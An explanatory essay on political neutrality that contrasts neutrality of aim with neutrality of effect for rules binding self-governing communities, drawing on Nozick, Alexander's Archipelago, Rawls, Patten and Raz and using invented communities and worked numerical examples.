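# Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect in rules between self-governing communities

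## Self-governing communities and the rules between them

Neutrality, in political philosophy, is the idea that the rules people live under should not take sides between rival views of how to live. Philosophers usually discuss it as a standard for a state and its citizens, but it also applies to the few common rules that bind many self-governing communities. Such rules are neutral in aim if justifying them doesn't require ranking one way of life above another, and neutral in effect if every way of life does equally well under them. The difference matters most to people whose way of life does badly under rules that nobody designed against them.

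A conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living. For one person that may be obeying God, for another making music or raising a large family, and many people hold a loose mixture of views that they have never written down. A community that practises a conception of the good builds institutions and habits around it, such as schools, feast days, and customs about marriage and money. Together these make up its way of life.

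Each community makes internal rules for its own members. Framework rules bind all the communities in their dealings with each other and with people who leave or join. A village's ban on alcohol is an internal rule. A ban on raiding the next village's granary is a framework rule, and so is a rule about what a villager may take with her when she moves away. Framework rules need a rule-keeper to interpret and enforce them.

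Two writers have described arrangements of this kind in some detail, forty years apart.

### Nozick's model of worlds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argues for a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. He concedes in the preface that such a state may seem "pale and unexciting", and he turns to utopian writing to answer the charge in the tenth chapter, *A Framework for Utopia*, which he first gave as a talk in 1969. He says that the chapter's argument stands independently of the rest of the book, so a reader can follow it without accepting his theory of rights.

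The chapter begins by supposing that someone could imagine any world, with any inhabitants, and then live in it. Every rational being in that world can stay or imagine a different world and move there, and so can the inhabitants of each new world. People keep leaving and creating worlds, though some worlds may eventually settle down. Nozick calls a world stable when everyone in it chooses to remain, which means that nobody there can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. He calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave for any other world, and an "east-berlin" if it prevents some of them from leaving.

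Nobody can create a stable association in which they are absolute monarch and exploit everyone else, because the others would prefer the same world without the monarch and would go there together. The same reasoning rules out exploitation by a group. A stable association contains no smaller group whose members would each be better off in an association of their own, because such a group would secede. Nozick relates this condition to what game theorists call the core, the set of divisions of goods from which no group can break away and, using only its own resources, make each of its members better off.

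From there he works out the terms on which people would live together. To ask whether others would stay in a world with a given person is the same as to ask whether those others, already living without her, would let her in. They will admit her only if

U(admitting her) ≥ U(excluding her),

where U is the value that the group places on each outcome, treated for simplicity as one number. So she cannot extract more from them than her presence is worth to them. She need not accept less either, since any association that offers less will lose her to one that offers a little more, and she can imagine as many associations as she likes. The bidding leaves her with her marginal contribution, the difference that her presence makes. Nozick allows one exception. The whole population of a world may accept some other principle, such as equal shares, and then they live by it. It has to be the whole population,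 because a dissenter will move to a world whose members divide things the way she prefers.

A person could imagine slaves who most want to serve in the imagined world and so would never leave it. To prevent this, Nozick rules out any world whose description entails that its inhabitants most want to live there, and any description that the imaginer knows will cause them to want it. Real communities are under no such restriction. All of them raise children, and most try to raise children who will want the life their community offers.

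He also does not prove that stable worlds exist. If a community of n people produced a total benefit of n² and shared it equally, each member would get n, so everybody would keep moving to larger communities. He is hopeful because he thinks people gain a great deal from living among others whose talents differ from their own, and that those others give up almost nothing to provide this benefit.

### From the model to real communities

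Nozick says the nearest real counterpart to the model is a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He calls this the framework. It falls short of the model in four ways. People cannot create the neighbours they want, so a way of life with too few adherents may have no community. Communities interfere with each other, whereas in the model they affect one another only by attracting each other's members. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving. Most of these differences give a rule-keeper work that would not exist in the model.

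Nozick admits that if some of the model's conditions are out of reach, satisfying more of the others can be worse than satisfying fewer. He claims only to make a case for the framework, and he gives several independent arguments. The first is that people differ. He lists three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Emma Goldman and the baseball manager Casey Stengel, and asks whether any one society would be best for them all. The second is that goods conflict, and different people will strike different balances between them. The third is that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, people are too complicated for anybody to work out its design in advance. Nozick would rather let many groups try their ideas and let people leave the ones they dislike. He calls this a filter device, as opposed to a design device, which starts from a blueprint.

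The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. A community may restrict which books circulate, regulate sexual behaviour or share all its income, and Nozick adds that it may require members who opt out of the sharing to leave. A nation may not do the same to its citizens. His reasons are that members of a small community meet face to face and cannot avoid what offends them, and that such a community can own its land jointly. He is less sure about a village whose land is not jointly held, and says he cannot resolve whether a majority there could ban nudity in the street or hand-holding by mixed-race couples.

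### The framework as common ground

Nozick claims that people with very different ideals can support the framework, and he sorts them by how they would treat those who disagree. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it, and they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians hope that everyone will come to live in one kind of community, but they will use only persuasion. They support the framework too, though they take no particular pleasure in the variety it allows. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into a single pattern, and they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them.

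In a footnote, Nozick sets out the reasoning of someone outside this common ground. This person believes that one pattern is best even for corrupt people, that corrupt people will never choose it, and that nothing can make them less corrupt. The person concludes that somebody must impose the pattern forever. People who reason this way have no motive to accept the framework unless they are too weak to impose the pattern themselves.

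The agreement among the others rests partly on forecasts. Missionary utopians support the framework because they expect free people to adopt their ideal eventually, and two missionaries with different ideals cannot both be right about that. Nozick acknowledges that the framework permits almost any vision and guarantees none. He thinks utopians should count that as a virtue, since each of their visions would fare worse under a rival's scheme. This gives utopians who fear losing a good reason to support the framework, but the reason is weaker for those who have good grounds to expect to win.

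Nozick holds that the framework itself must always stay voluntary, although individuals may bind themselves by contract inside it. He held a similar view to the end of his career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes him as saying in 2001 that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights (rights against interference).

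### Alexander's Archipelago

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, proposes much the same scheme in response to a different worry. Alexander argues that leaving individuals free to do as they please does not fully protect them, because other people's choices shape the surroundings in which they choose. A cigarette billboard injures nobody directly, yet more people smoke where there are billboards. If the law may stop only violence and theft, people who want a different environment have no way to get one. But once it may stop any indirect harm, each group can call its neighbours' habits harmful, and the groups go back to fighting over whose habits to ban.

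He proposes letting groups separate. In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up towns that permit only wholesome films. Other groups set up towns where every film must have strong minority characters, where business is unregulated, or where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A charter usually states a colony's ideals and its form of government, which may be an absolute monarchy.

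The colonies then form a united government, UniGov, which is the rule-keeper. Alexander gives it these tasks:

- It bans war between communities, and keeps an army, to which all of them contribute, for use against invaders.
- It stops harms that spill over borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands.
- It lets each community decide how much contact with outside media it will have, and forbids others to broadcast at it or import televisions into it.
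- It guarantees freedom of movement. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy for a free ticket out, and UniGov uses overwhelming force against a community that tries to prevent this.
- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every child, whatever other schooling the child receives, to describe the other communities and explain how to leave.
- It collects taxes, including extra tax from people who enjoy the benefits of a high-tax community and then move away to avoid paying for them.

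UniGov does more than Alexander suggests when he says that it "does very very little", and its compulsory lesson affects every household with a child. He treats Archipelago as a pure case with which to compare real societies, not as a policy proposal, because, he points out, there is no empty frontier and few people move house for political reasons.

In another version of the post, Alexander writes that Nozick reached this utopia from libertarian principles, the blogger Mencius Moldbug from conservative ones, and Alexander himself from liberal ones, through an online role-playing game he invented without knowing of the other two. This gives some support to Nozick's claim of common ground, though all three were designing a system for other people to live in.

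### Four rules the schemes share

Both schemes forbid communities from using force against one another. Nozick would have a central authority prevent invasions and the seizure of people or assets, and settle disputes that the communities cannot settle peacefully. He leaves open who would control this authority, saying he has nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

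Both also give individuals an exit right, an enforceable right to leave. Alexander's version is simpler, providing an embassy and a free ticket out. Nozick lists cases that make the right hard to specify. A member may have been educated at the community's expense after explicitly agreeing to use her skills there. She may be leaving a family behind or escaping a punishment. There must also be a rule about what property she may take with her.

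The third rule is some protection of children, about which Nozick is much vaguer than Alexander. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what alternatives the world contains, but that their parents may think it important that they never hear of the sexually free community a hundred miles away. He does not resolve this conflict. He is firmer that nobody may make adults sit through an information programme or a waiting period before they join a community.

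The two schemes differ most on the fourth rule, which covers the division of resources. Nozick holds that no nation may compel one community to give wealth to another, so each keeps whatever it legitimately has. Alexander provides ships and unsettled land for new communities and, when he discusses racial separatists, adds taxes that redistribute wealth from richer communities to poorer ones. Even a scheme without such taxes divides resources, because it determines who holds which land at the start.

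### Four communities and one rule

Four invented communities illustrate how a framework rule affects different ways of life. The first is a strict religious farming community that works its land with simple tools, keeps outside media away and hopes its children will stay. The second is an open city that admits anyone willing to obey its laws and has no common faith or purpose. The third is a commune that pools all income and pays every member an equal share. The fourth is a missionary movement with a few settlements. Its members believe they have a duty to seek converts everywhere, but only by persuasion.

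In its plainest form, the exit right allows any adult to leave any community at any time, and nobody may use force or threats to stop them. The rule does not refer to any religion, kind of work or view of property. A defender can justify it without claiming that life in the city is better than life on the farm, for instance by arguing that nobody should have to live as a captive. Nozick would add that unequal results do not count against such a rule. In an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says that unequal holdings under a minimal state would show it to be non-neutral only if its rules had no independent justification.

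The exit right still affects the communities unequally. A departure barely affects the open city, since somebody else arrives the next day. The farming community loses a worker it spent eighteen years raising, and few outsiders want to take her place. In the commune, the members with most to gain by leaving are the ones whose earnings support the rest. Suppose nine members earn 20 each and a tenth earns 120. The pool is 300, and everyone receives 30. If the tenth member leaves and keeps her earnings, she goes from 30 to 120 and the other nine fall to 20. One would expect this from Nozick's model, in which equal sharing lasts only while every member accepts the principle. The missionary movement can lose members too, but it needs the exit right to grow, because people must be able to leave their own communities to join its settlements.

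## Neutrality of aim

Neutrality of aim is a standard for the reasons behind a rule. A defender of the exit right can point to those reasons to call it neutral, even though the farming community loses more people to it than the city does. Collis Tahzib (2019) writes in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* that philosophers define state neutrality in terms of justifications far more often than in any other way. He adds that critics and supporters of neutrality often talk past each other. Critics object that any political arrangement will help some ways of life more than others, and supporters reply that they meant only to defend neutral justifications.

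### Patten's scheme

The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), reduces policy-making to one line:

With intentions I, the state adopts policy P, which has expected effects E.

Neutrality of effect is about E. Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, is about P. Most other defenders of neutrality look at I, but "intention" can mean two things. It can mean a policy's aim, which is the state of affairs that the state wants to bring about, or its justification, which is the state's fundamental reason for adopting it. Patten defines a requirement for each:

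- A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful.
- A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of some conception of the good.

A government that funds a church because it believes the church's teaching violates both neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification. A policy can also violate only one of them. Suppose that the farming community's religion forbids fighting, and the rule-keeper pays for that religion's schools in every other community so that the religion will spread and violence will fall. This violates neutrality of aim, because the rule-keeper wants one religion to gain followers. It does not violate neutrality of justification, because the rule-keeper thinks the religion is useful, not that it is true or that its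 followers live better lives. Now suppose that the rule-keeper thinks farm life is the noblest kind and declares a yearly holiday in its honour, without wanting or expecting anyone to live differently. This violates neutrality of justification, because the only reason for the holiday is a judgement that farm life is better. It does not violate neutrality of aim, because the holiday is not meant to make farm life more successful.

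Other communities could fairly complain about both the schools and the holiday, so it makes sense to use "neutrality of aim" broadly, to cover both of Patten's requirements. A rule is neutral in this sense if nobody intends it to favour a conception of the good and its justification does not depend on ranking one conception above another.

Whether a rule is neutral in aim depends on the reasons for it as well as its wording. One person may defend the exit right by arguing that nobody should have to live as a captive, and another by arguing that a life people choose is better than one they inherit. The rule is worded identically in both cases, but the second defence ranks the city's way of life above the farm's.

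### Rawls's list

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to find principles of justice that would be fair to citizens who disagree about religion and morality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing these principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own conceptions of the good. *Neutrality* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, cites the veil as the reason readers commonly take his theory to require a neutral state.

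Rawls was wary of the word "neutrality". He distinguished its meanings in the article *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988) and again in the fifth lecture of *Political Liberalism* (1993).

Rawls starts with procedural neutrality. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to any moral values. Since that may be impossible, Rawls also allows a weaker version, in which they appeal only to values such as impartiality, consistency, and an equal chance for each side to present its claims. He says that his own theory, justice as fairness, is not procedurally neutral, because it starts from more substantial ideas than these. George Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, identifies two of them: that society is a fair system of cooperation, and that people can form and revise a conception of the good and can live with others on fair terms.

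Rawls then turns to neutrality of aim. In general terms, institutions and policies have it if citizens can endorse them as part of a shared public conception of justice. He lists three more specific things that it might mean:

- The state gives all citizens an equal opportunity to pursue any conception of the good they freely hold.
- The state does nothing with the intention of promoting one comprehensive doctrine over another, or of giving more help to those who follow it. (A comprehensive doctrine is a view, such as a religion, that covers most or all of what matters in life.)
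- The state does nothing that makes people more likely to adopt one conception of the good than another, unless it cancels or compensates for the effect.

Rawls limits the requirement of equal opportunity to permissible conceptions of the good, meaning those that respect the principles of justice, because a just state cannot help people pursue a way of life that depends on enslaving others. With that change, he thinks justice as fairness may meet the requirement, depending on what "equal opportunity" means. He accepts the ban on intentional favouritism as it stands. He gives up the requirement about which conceptions people are likely to adopt, which he calls neutrality of effect or influence, because he thinks no just constitution could meet it. Klosko writes that, by Rawls's own account, justice as fairness satisfies neutrality of aim but not neutrality of procedure or effect.

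The ban on favouritism still lets the state use some ideas about what is good. Rawls says in the 1988 article that readers misunderstand him if they think a liberal conception of justice can treat goods only as instruments or as matters of individual choice. He names five ideas of the good that his theory uses. One is primary goods, such as rights and income, which citizens need whatever their plans are. Another is political virtues, such as tolerance and civility. A state may encourage tolerance because citizens cannot cooperate fairly without it, but not because tolerant people lead better private lives.

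Rawls also applies neutrality more narrowly than some of his readers assume. Patten points out that *Political Liberalism* restricts it to what Rawls calls constitutional essentials, such as the structure of government and the basic rights of citizens. This restriction makes little difference to framework rules, because they are few and basic. A rule about who may leave a community is about as close to a constitutional essential as communities can have without a common state.

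### Larmore and Kymlicka on justification

Charles Larmore also calls neutrality procedural in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), but he uses the word differently from Rawls. For Larmore, a political decision is neutral if its makers can justify it without appealing to the supposed superiority of any conception of the good life. This is close to Patten's neutrality of justification. A justification can draw on substantial ideas about fairness without ranking ways of life, so justice as fairness can meet Larmore's standard even though it fails the one Rawls calls procedural.

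Larmore also wants a neutral argument for neutrality itself, and he looks for it in a norm of rational dialogue. When two people disagree but wish to go on talking, each should set the disputed beliefs aside and argue from beliefs they still share. They may then settle the dispute or find a way around it. Larmore adds that people owe one another equal respect, which gives the stronger party a reason to go on talking even when it could impose its view.

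Larmore uses the same two levels to criticise John Stuart Mill, as *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains. He thinks Mill's principles about when the law may interfere with people are neutral between conceptions of the good life, but that Mill's argument for them is not, because it relies on the value of individuality, which many people reasonably doubt. Patten sees no fault in defending neutral principles with a non-neutral argument, and he bases his own version of neutrality on a value he does not claim is neutral.

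Will Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, separates "consequential" neutrality, which concerns a policy's results, from "justificatory" neutrality, which forbids the state to defend a policy by ranking the worth of different ways of life. He reads Rawls as requiring only justificatory neutrality. That reading explains why Rawls could defend civil liberties while knowing that some ways of life would lose followers under them. But Kymlicka's standard permits the rule-keeper to pay for the peaceful religion's schools, since the reason it gives ranks nobody's way of life, while Rawls's ban on favouritism forbids the policy because the rule-keeper means to promote one comprehensive doctrine over others.

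Tahzib thinks it is a mistake to reduce neutrality to justification. He argues that consequences, justifications and intentions are all dimensions of neutrality, and that a state can be more or less neutral along each. He does not hold the neutralist view himself, since he believes that the state should promote good lives, but he wants to present it in its strongest form.

### Rules that benefit some people more

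In a passage called "The Nonneutral State", Nozick claims that unequal holdings alone do not make a minimal state non-neutral, and he supports this with the example of a law against rape. He supposes that some men are potential rapists of women and that no women are potential rapists of anyone. The law then benefits women more than men, but it would be absurd for a potential rapist to call it sexist. People have a right to control their own bodies, which is a reason for the law regardless of who gains from it.

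Nozick adds the condition that people must have introduced the rule, or must keep it, for something like the reasons that justify it, and not for the sake of the unequal benefits. In brackets he asks, without answering, how to view a rule that has a good independent justification but survives because its supporters like the unequal benefits.

The argument succeeds against anyone who infers bias from unequal results alone, but it doesn't make every independently justified rule neutral between ways of life. Suppose the rule-keeper bans gambling in every community because it sincerely believes that gambling degrades people. This reason doesn't depend on who gains from the ban, but it is still a judgement about how people should live, so the ban fails neutrality of justification. Nozick would also oppose the ban, but on the ground that it violates the gamblers' rights. His argument protects the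 minimal state only if the state's rules have a justification that doesn't rank ways of life, and he thinks rights supply one.

The example also makes the matter look easier than it is, because a potential rapist loses nothing he had any claim to. Parents on the farm whose grown daughter leaves for the city have lost something they could decently hope for, even if they had no right to keep her there by force. If there is a good reason for the exit right, they can't fairly say that somebody designed it against them, but they have still lost something.

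Nozick also says that calling a rule non-neutral presupposes that it is unfair. If so, the farmers cannot use the rule's lack of neutrality as evidence that it treats them unfairly, because they would have to prove the unfairness first. Patten uses the word differently. He holds that a state can identify a departure from neutrality and then weigh it against other considerations, which will sometimes justify it. His usage is more helpful for judging framework rules because it lets a community say what has gone wrong before everyone agrees on whether the rule is fair overall.

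### A church established for the sake of order

Patten, drawing on the philosopher Richard Arneson, describes a case in which a state has neutral intentions when it establishes a church, giving it an official status that no other church has. Many people would choose establishment as their clearest example of a state that isn't neutral. The legislators in this case do not know whether the majority's religion is true or valuable. They establish it because they expect many citizens to see the state as more legitimate if it associates itself with their religion, and a state with more authority can pursue its other goals more effectively.

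The policies aim to make the state more effective, and their justification is that an effective state is desirable. Neither the aim nor the justification refers to the worth of the religion. Patten concludes that too many policies count as neutral under standards based on intention.

Whether the legislators violate neutrality of aim, however, depends on the details of their plan. If most citizens already belong to the church, the legislators can use its prestige without caring whether it gains members. But if they hope to unite the country by drawing everyone into the church, they violate neutrality of aim because they want the church to grow, even though they want this only as a means. Rawls's ban on favouritism may be broader. It covers policies by which the state intends to give more help to the followers of one doctrine, so it plausibly forbids paying salaries only to the official clergy,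 whatever the legislators hope to gain.

A supporter of neutral justification could also require, as Patten does, that a neutral state's reasons be plausible and weighty enough, as well as free of judgements about the good. This excludes a flimsy excuse, but not the reason of a government that is close to collapse and really would be stronger with the church's support.

Another possibility is to require a justification from values that everyone shares. In *Value Engaged*, Brian Feltham discusses a view of this kind, which he attributes to the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. The case for the church might meet even this requirement, since members of minority religions also want an effective government. Feltham's objection to Nagel explains why they may still reject it. People who share a value can deny that it settles the question, because they weigh it against other values that not everyone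 shares. A religious dissenter may want an effective government and still think it worse for that government to honour a false god. She then has no good reason to accept the legislators' conclusion, even though she accepts all their premises.

Communities could face a milder version of this. A rule-keeper might hold its courts in the missionary movement's temples because people already behave respectfully there. This would be a sound practical reason, and the rule-keeper would have no wish to help the movement. But a farmer complaining of an unpaid debt would have to enter another faith's temple to be heard.

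### A rule that communities support for different reasons

Patten's definitions fit a single state whose lawmakers share a purpose, but framework rules may come from communities that want different things. Suppose the four communities meet and adopt the exit right. The city votes for it because it wants more workers. The missionaries believe their faith is the true one and want people to be free to come to it. The commune thinks sharing has moral worth only when people share willingly. The farmers dislike the rule but agree to it in return for protection by a common army.

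If a partisan motive on any side makes a rule partisan, this rule is not neutral in aim. The city and the missionaries are trying to make their own ways of life more successful, and the commune's reason is a judgement about what makes a life good. Almost no negotiated rule would be neutral by this standard, since communities negotiate largely to protect their own way of life.

A more lenient test disregards motives and requires only that a neutral justification exist. Patten's wording allows this, because he says a neutral state pursues policies that "are, or could be, supported by appropriate reasons". The exit right easily passes this test, but a malicious rule can pass too. Suppose the other three communities want the farmers gone and so ban horse-drawn carts from the shared roads. Slow carts do cause accidents, and if they cause enough, the ban has a weighty neutral justification, even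 though safety played no part in its adoption.

Nozick's condition falls between these two. It concerns people's reasons for introducing or keeping a rule, so a rule with a partisan origin can become neutral later. One test is whether its supporters still defend it when they no longer gain from it. If the city went on defending the exit right after it began to lose people to the farm, it would evidently care about something besides its own growth. The rule-keeper's reasons matter too, because it has to interpret the rule in hard cases. Suppose the farmers ask a departing worker to stay until the harvest is in. A rule-keeper that sees the exit right as protection against captivity might allow a short delay by agreement, while one that sees it as a way to supply the city with labour would reject the request.

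Rawls deals with mixed motives by separating the design of the principles from their acceptance. In Klosko's account, he first builds the principles from ideas he takes to be implicit in the public culture of a liberal society, without reference to anyone's comprehensive doctrine. He checks only afterwards whether followers of the different doctrines could accept them. These followers may have different reasons for accepting the principles, but this doesn't make the principles partisan, because none of those reasons shaped them. The four communities could follow the same order if they based the exit right on a conviction they already shared, for example that nobody may hold another person by force.

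Klosko objects that Rawls never shows that citizens share his starting ideas, or that they would agree on what those ideas mean. Communities that live apart, and in the farmers' case keep outside media away, probably have even less in common to start from. The farmers at the meeting accepted the exit right in exchange for an army, not as a matter of principle. If they stop needing the army, they will have no reason of their own to let people leave.

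## Neutrality of effect

Neutrality of effect is a standard for how a rule affects ways of life, whatever the reasons behind the rule. Sofianopoulos (1995), in *Three Views of Political Philosophizing and the Idea of State Neutrality*, lists its other names: neutrality of influence, neutrality of outcome and Kymlicka's term, consequential neutrality.

In Patten's definition, a state violates neutrality of effect when it adopts a policy that makes some conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, without also adopting offsetting policies that change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree. The test therefore applies to a whole package of policies. The rule-keeper may build a road that mainly helps the open city, provided it also does something that helps the farming community as much. The definition does not specify what counts as success,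 which baseline is appropriate, or when two changes are of the same degree.

### Two measures of success

Patten measures success in two ways. A conception of the good gains in popularity when more people hold it, and in realizability when the people who hold it can live by it more easily. It can gain in one without gaining in the other. A faith might win thousands of converts through the printing press without its fasts becoming easier to keep. Cheap candles would help a sect that prays at night even if nobody new joined.

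Patten adapts the pair from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who attacks political neutrality in the fifth chapter of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes much of that chapter. Raz's modest principle requires neutrality only about each person's chances of living by the ideal he already has (realizability). His more radical principle adds neutrality about how likely a person is to adopt one conception rather than another (popularity). Raz assumes that neutralists mean the radical principle, since they say little that bears on the choice. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replies that liberals need only the modest principle and could never satisfy the radical one.

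Raz's formulation, quoted in *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990), is even more demanding. Under it, a main goal of government, with priority over every other, is to give all persons an equal ability to live by any ideal they choose and to promote it in their society. The missionary movement would welcome the inclusion of promotion, since a rule that makes converts harder to win also makes its members' way of life harder to live.

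Lehning adopts this principle, though he softens "equal prospect" to "reasonable opportunity", and concludes from Rawls's requirement of equal opportunity that Rawls defends it too. But Rawls offers people fair means without guaranteeing equal success. Two people with the same rights and the same income may not be equally likely to succeed if one wants to keep bees and the other wants to build a cathedral. Kymlicka's distinction between consequential and justificatory neutrality helps to prevent this kind of confusion.

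### Helping and hindering to the same degree

For Raz, a neutral party must be able to affect the fortunes of both sides and must help or hinder them equally. He calls this principled neutrality if the party acts as it does because the effects are equal, and by-product neutrality if it acts for other reasons. Patten's definition doesn't mention the state's reasons, so by-product neutrality satisfies it. But by-product neutrality gives the communities little security, because a rule-keeper that never cared about equal effects has no reason to change its rules when the effects become unequal.

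Equal help can also leave the parties very unequal. Raz borrows a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The elder is stronger and will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concludes that acting neutrally can be unfair. Sofianopoulos thinks the case troubles us only because we expect more than neutrality from a parent, whereas hardly anyone expects a neutral country to help the weaker army. It isn't obvious whether a rule-keeper is more like the father or the neutral country. The communities never chose it as a parent, but they depend on it for protection.

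The phrase "the same degree" is also ambiguous. If a rule brings 50 new members to a community of 100 and 50 to a community of 10,000, both gain equally by headcount, but the smaller grows by 50 per cent and the larger by 0.5 per cent.

Raz also distinguishes narrow from comprehensive neutrality by which kinds of help count. Narrow neutrality requires equal help only with things the parties would not want if they had no conflict. Comprehensive neutrality requires equal help with everything relevant to the conflict. A country that sells weapons to one of two warring states violates narrow neutrality. If it only keeps selling food to one of them, it violates comprehensive neutrality but not narrow neutrality. Similarly, a rule-keeper that prints the city's recruiting leaflets is not even narrowly neutral. A rule-keeper that maintains the city's road is still narrowly neutral, even though young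 farmers use the road to leave, because the city would want it without the conflict.

Raz argues that a conflict between conceptions of the good is comprehensive, because people devote their whole lives to pursuing a good life. Sadurski disagrees, because he thinks that most conceptions of the good depend on particular resources and that most disputes are about something specific, such as a law against obscene books. If a militantly atheist state stops a man from becoming a priest, extra opportunities in sport or foreign travel won't satisfy him, but the state could still be neutral about the resources his ambition requires. Iwasa answers that a state which permits priests disappoints citizens who want to live in an atheist society. Separate communities weaken Iwasa's answer, since the atheists can have a society of their own, but not Raz's argument as it applies to the farmers, whose faith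 covers tools, marriage, schooling and news from outside. A market day or a radio mast may influence whether the farmers' children stay as much as any leaflet does.

### The exit right in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how popularity and realizability can diverge. The farming community and the open city have 1,000 members each. Under the old law, the farm's elders could forbid anyone to leave. A new exit right ends this power, and 300 people move from the farm to the city. The farm's way of life now has 30 per cent fewer adherents, and the city's has 30 per cent more.

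Those who stay on the farm may still find their way of life easier to keep. The people who left probably included those who skipped prayers, hid radios and argued for tractors. If the farm has 7,000 acres, there are now 10 acres for each member instead of 7.

They may also find it harder. Patten observes that when policies draw people away from a way of life, the departures can raise its cost for those who remain and weaken its institutions. Suppose the farm's school and meeting house cost 21,000 a year to run. Each member's share rises from 21 to 30. Whether the extra land makes up for this depends on how the farmers live, which the membership figures don't show.

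The exit right might reduce realizability even if no one leaves. Sofianopoulos considers the objection that communal life has a different meaning, and less significance, when members can easily give it up. A farmer who wanted to bind herself for life can no longer do so. Sofianopoulos reports Kymlicka's reply that the impossibility of leaving should never count as an essential part of a conception of the good, because people must be able to revise their conceptions. This may be a good reason to keep the exit right, but it is less convincing as a measurement of the right's effects, because it disregards something the farmer says she has lost. Another reply is that staying means more to people who could leave, which is probably true of some farmers and not of others.

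If these 2,000 people are the whole population, the rule-keeper in the example would have to entice 300 people back to the farm to offset the effect. Each community can gain members only from the other, so both can change in popularity to the same degree only if neither changes at all. If the rule-keeper could recruit from outside, it could leave the city alone and find 600 new farmers, which would bring both communities to 1,300.

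### Three baselines

The conclusion that the farm has lost and the city has gained comes from comparing the exit right with the previous law. But that law kept 300 people on the farm against their will, and the farmers can count those people's departure as a loss only if they treat keeping them there as normal.

Suppose instead that the baseline is no contact, and that without trade the farm could support only 600 people and the city only 900. Under the exit right they have 700 and 1,300, so the farm has gained 100 members from their dealings with each other and the city has gained 400. The old law was equally lopsided in the farm's favor, since it left the farm 400 above this baseline and the city only 100.

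A third baseline gives every person an equal share of resources. Suppose each of the two communities owns 1,000 shares. If the people who leave take nothing with them, the 700 remaining farmers have about 1.43 shares each, and the 1,300 people in the city have about 0.77 each. The exit right has then favoured the farmers, measured by the resources people have for living as they wish. If every leaver takes one share, everyone still has one, and the rule is neutral by this measure.

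Raz sets out an argument that this difficulty is general, because there are always several baselines that give conflicting verdicts and no rational grounds for preferring one of them. He illustrates a related problem with Uruguay, which had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that both countries could use but only one lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to supply the country that lacked it to be neutral, yet most people would say that doing so would have broken its neutrality.

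Sadurski proposes measuring effects against what the parties could rationally expect when they entered the conflict, including any help from others. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions, even in the same circumstances. Expectations also depend on the existing law. The elders under the old law could rationally expect to keep their members, just as a slaveholder in a slave society could expect to keep his slaves.

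Some immigrant communities propose another baseline. Sofianopoulos reports that they often understand neutrality as entitling them to the means to avoid assimilation, so that their membership would depend only on births and deaths. By that standard, the farm has a complaint whenever anyone leaves, as does every community that loses a convert to the missionaries. The missionary movement could grow only through births.

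Some baselines may still be better than others. There is a strong case against measuring effects from a law that held people captive. But making that case requires saying what people are entitled to, which is what the farmers and the city disagree about. This problem is one of several reasons many philosophers think no state could achieve neutrality of effect.

### Why a community might still want it

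If a well-meant rule causes a community to die out, its school still closes and its last members still have nobody to marry. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, finds justificatory neutrality more plausible than neutrality of effect, but he accepts a point from Michael Pendlebury that brings the two closer together. When a policy disadvantages a group, its members may sometimes reasonably give less weight to the policy's justification, even if that justification doesn't rank ways of life. The argument that nobody should live as a captive may completely persuade the city, while the farmers can accept that it is neutral and still find it weaker because they bear nearly all of the burden.

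*Neutrality, Political* asks whether the principle of neutrality requires neutral reasons for legislation or, more demandingly, an equal impact, and concludes that the answer depends on the values behind the principle. Neutral reasons do much to ensure that nobody's way of life is officially ranked below another. But if the purpose is to let people live by their convictions, it is strange to ignore whether they can. Patten rejects neutrality of effect but offers its supporters a comparison, remarking that it would be odd to say that someone who does nothing while a bully beats up a weakling is not taking sides.

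Effects are also easier to check than motives. The farmers cannot observe the motives of the people who banned horse-drawn carts from the shared roads, but they can count the families who have left since. Unequal effects give a weak community grounds to demand an explanation, even though they do not prove that anyone meant harm.

### Costly ways of life

Some ways of life cost more than others, and equal effects might seem to require giving more to the people who hold them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a farmer needs 20 a year to live as his faith requires, while a missionary, who has to travel, needs 40. The rule-keeper has 40 to divide between them. With 20 each, the farmer has all he needs and the missionary has half. To bring them equally close to their ideals, the rule-keeper must give each person

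(that person's cost ÷ everyone's costs added together) × the sum available.

The farmer then gets about 13.3 and the missionary about 26.7, which is two-thirds of what each needs. If the missionary decides that his faith requires him to cross oceans, and his costs rise to 80, the farmer's share falls to 8 and the missionary's rises to 32. Each now has two-fifths of what he needs, and the farmer is poorer because the missionary's religious commitments became more expensive.

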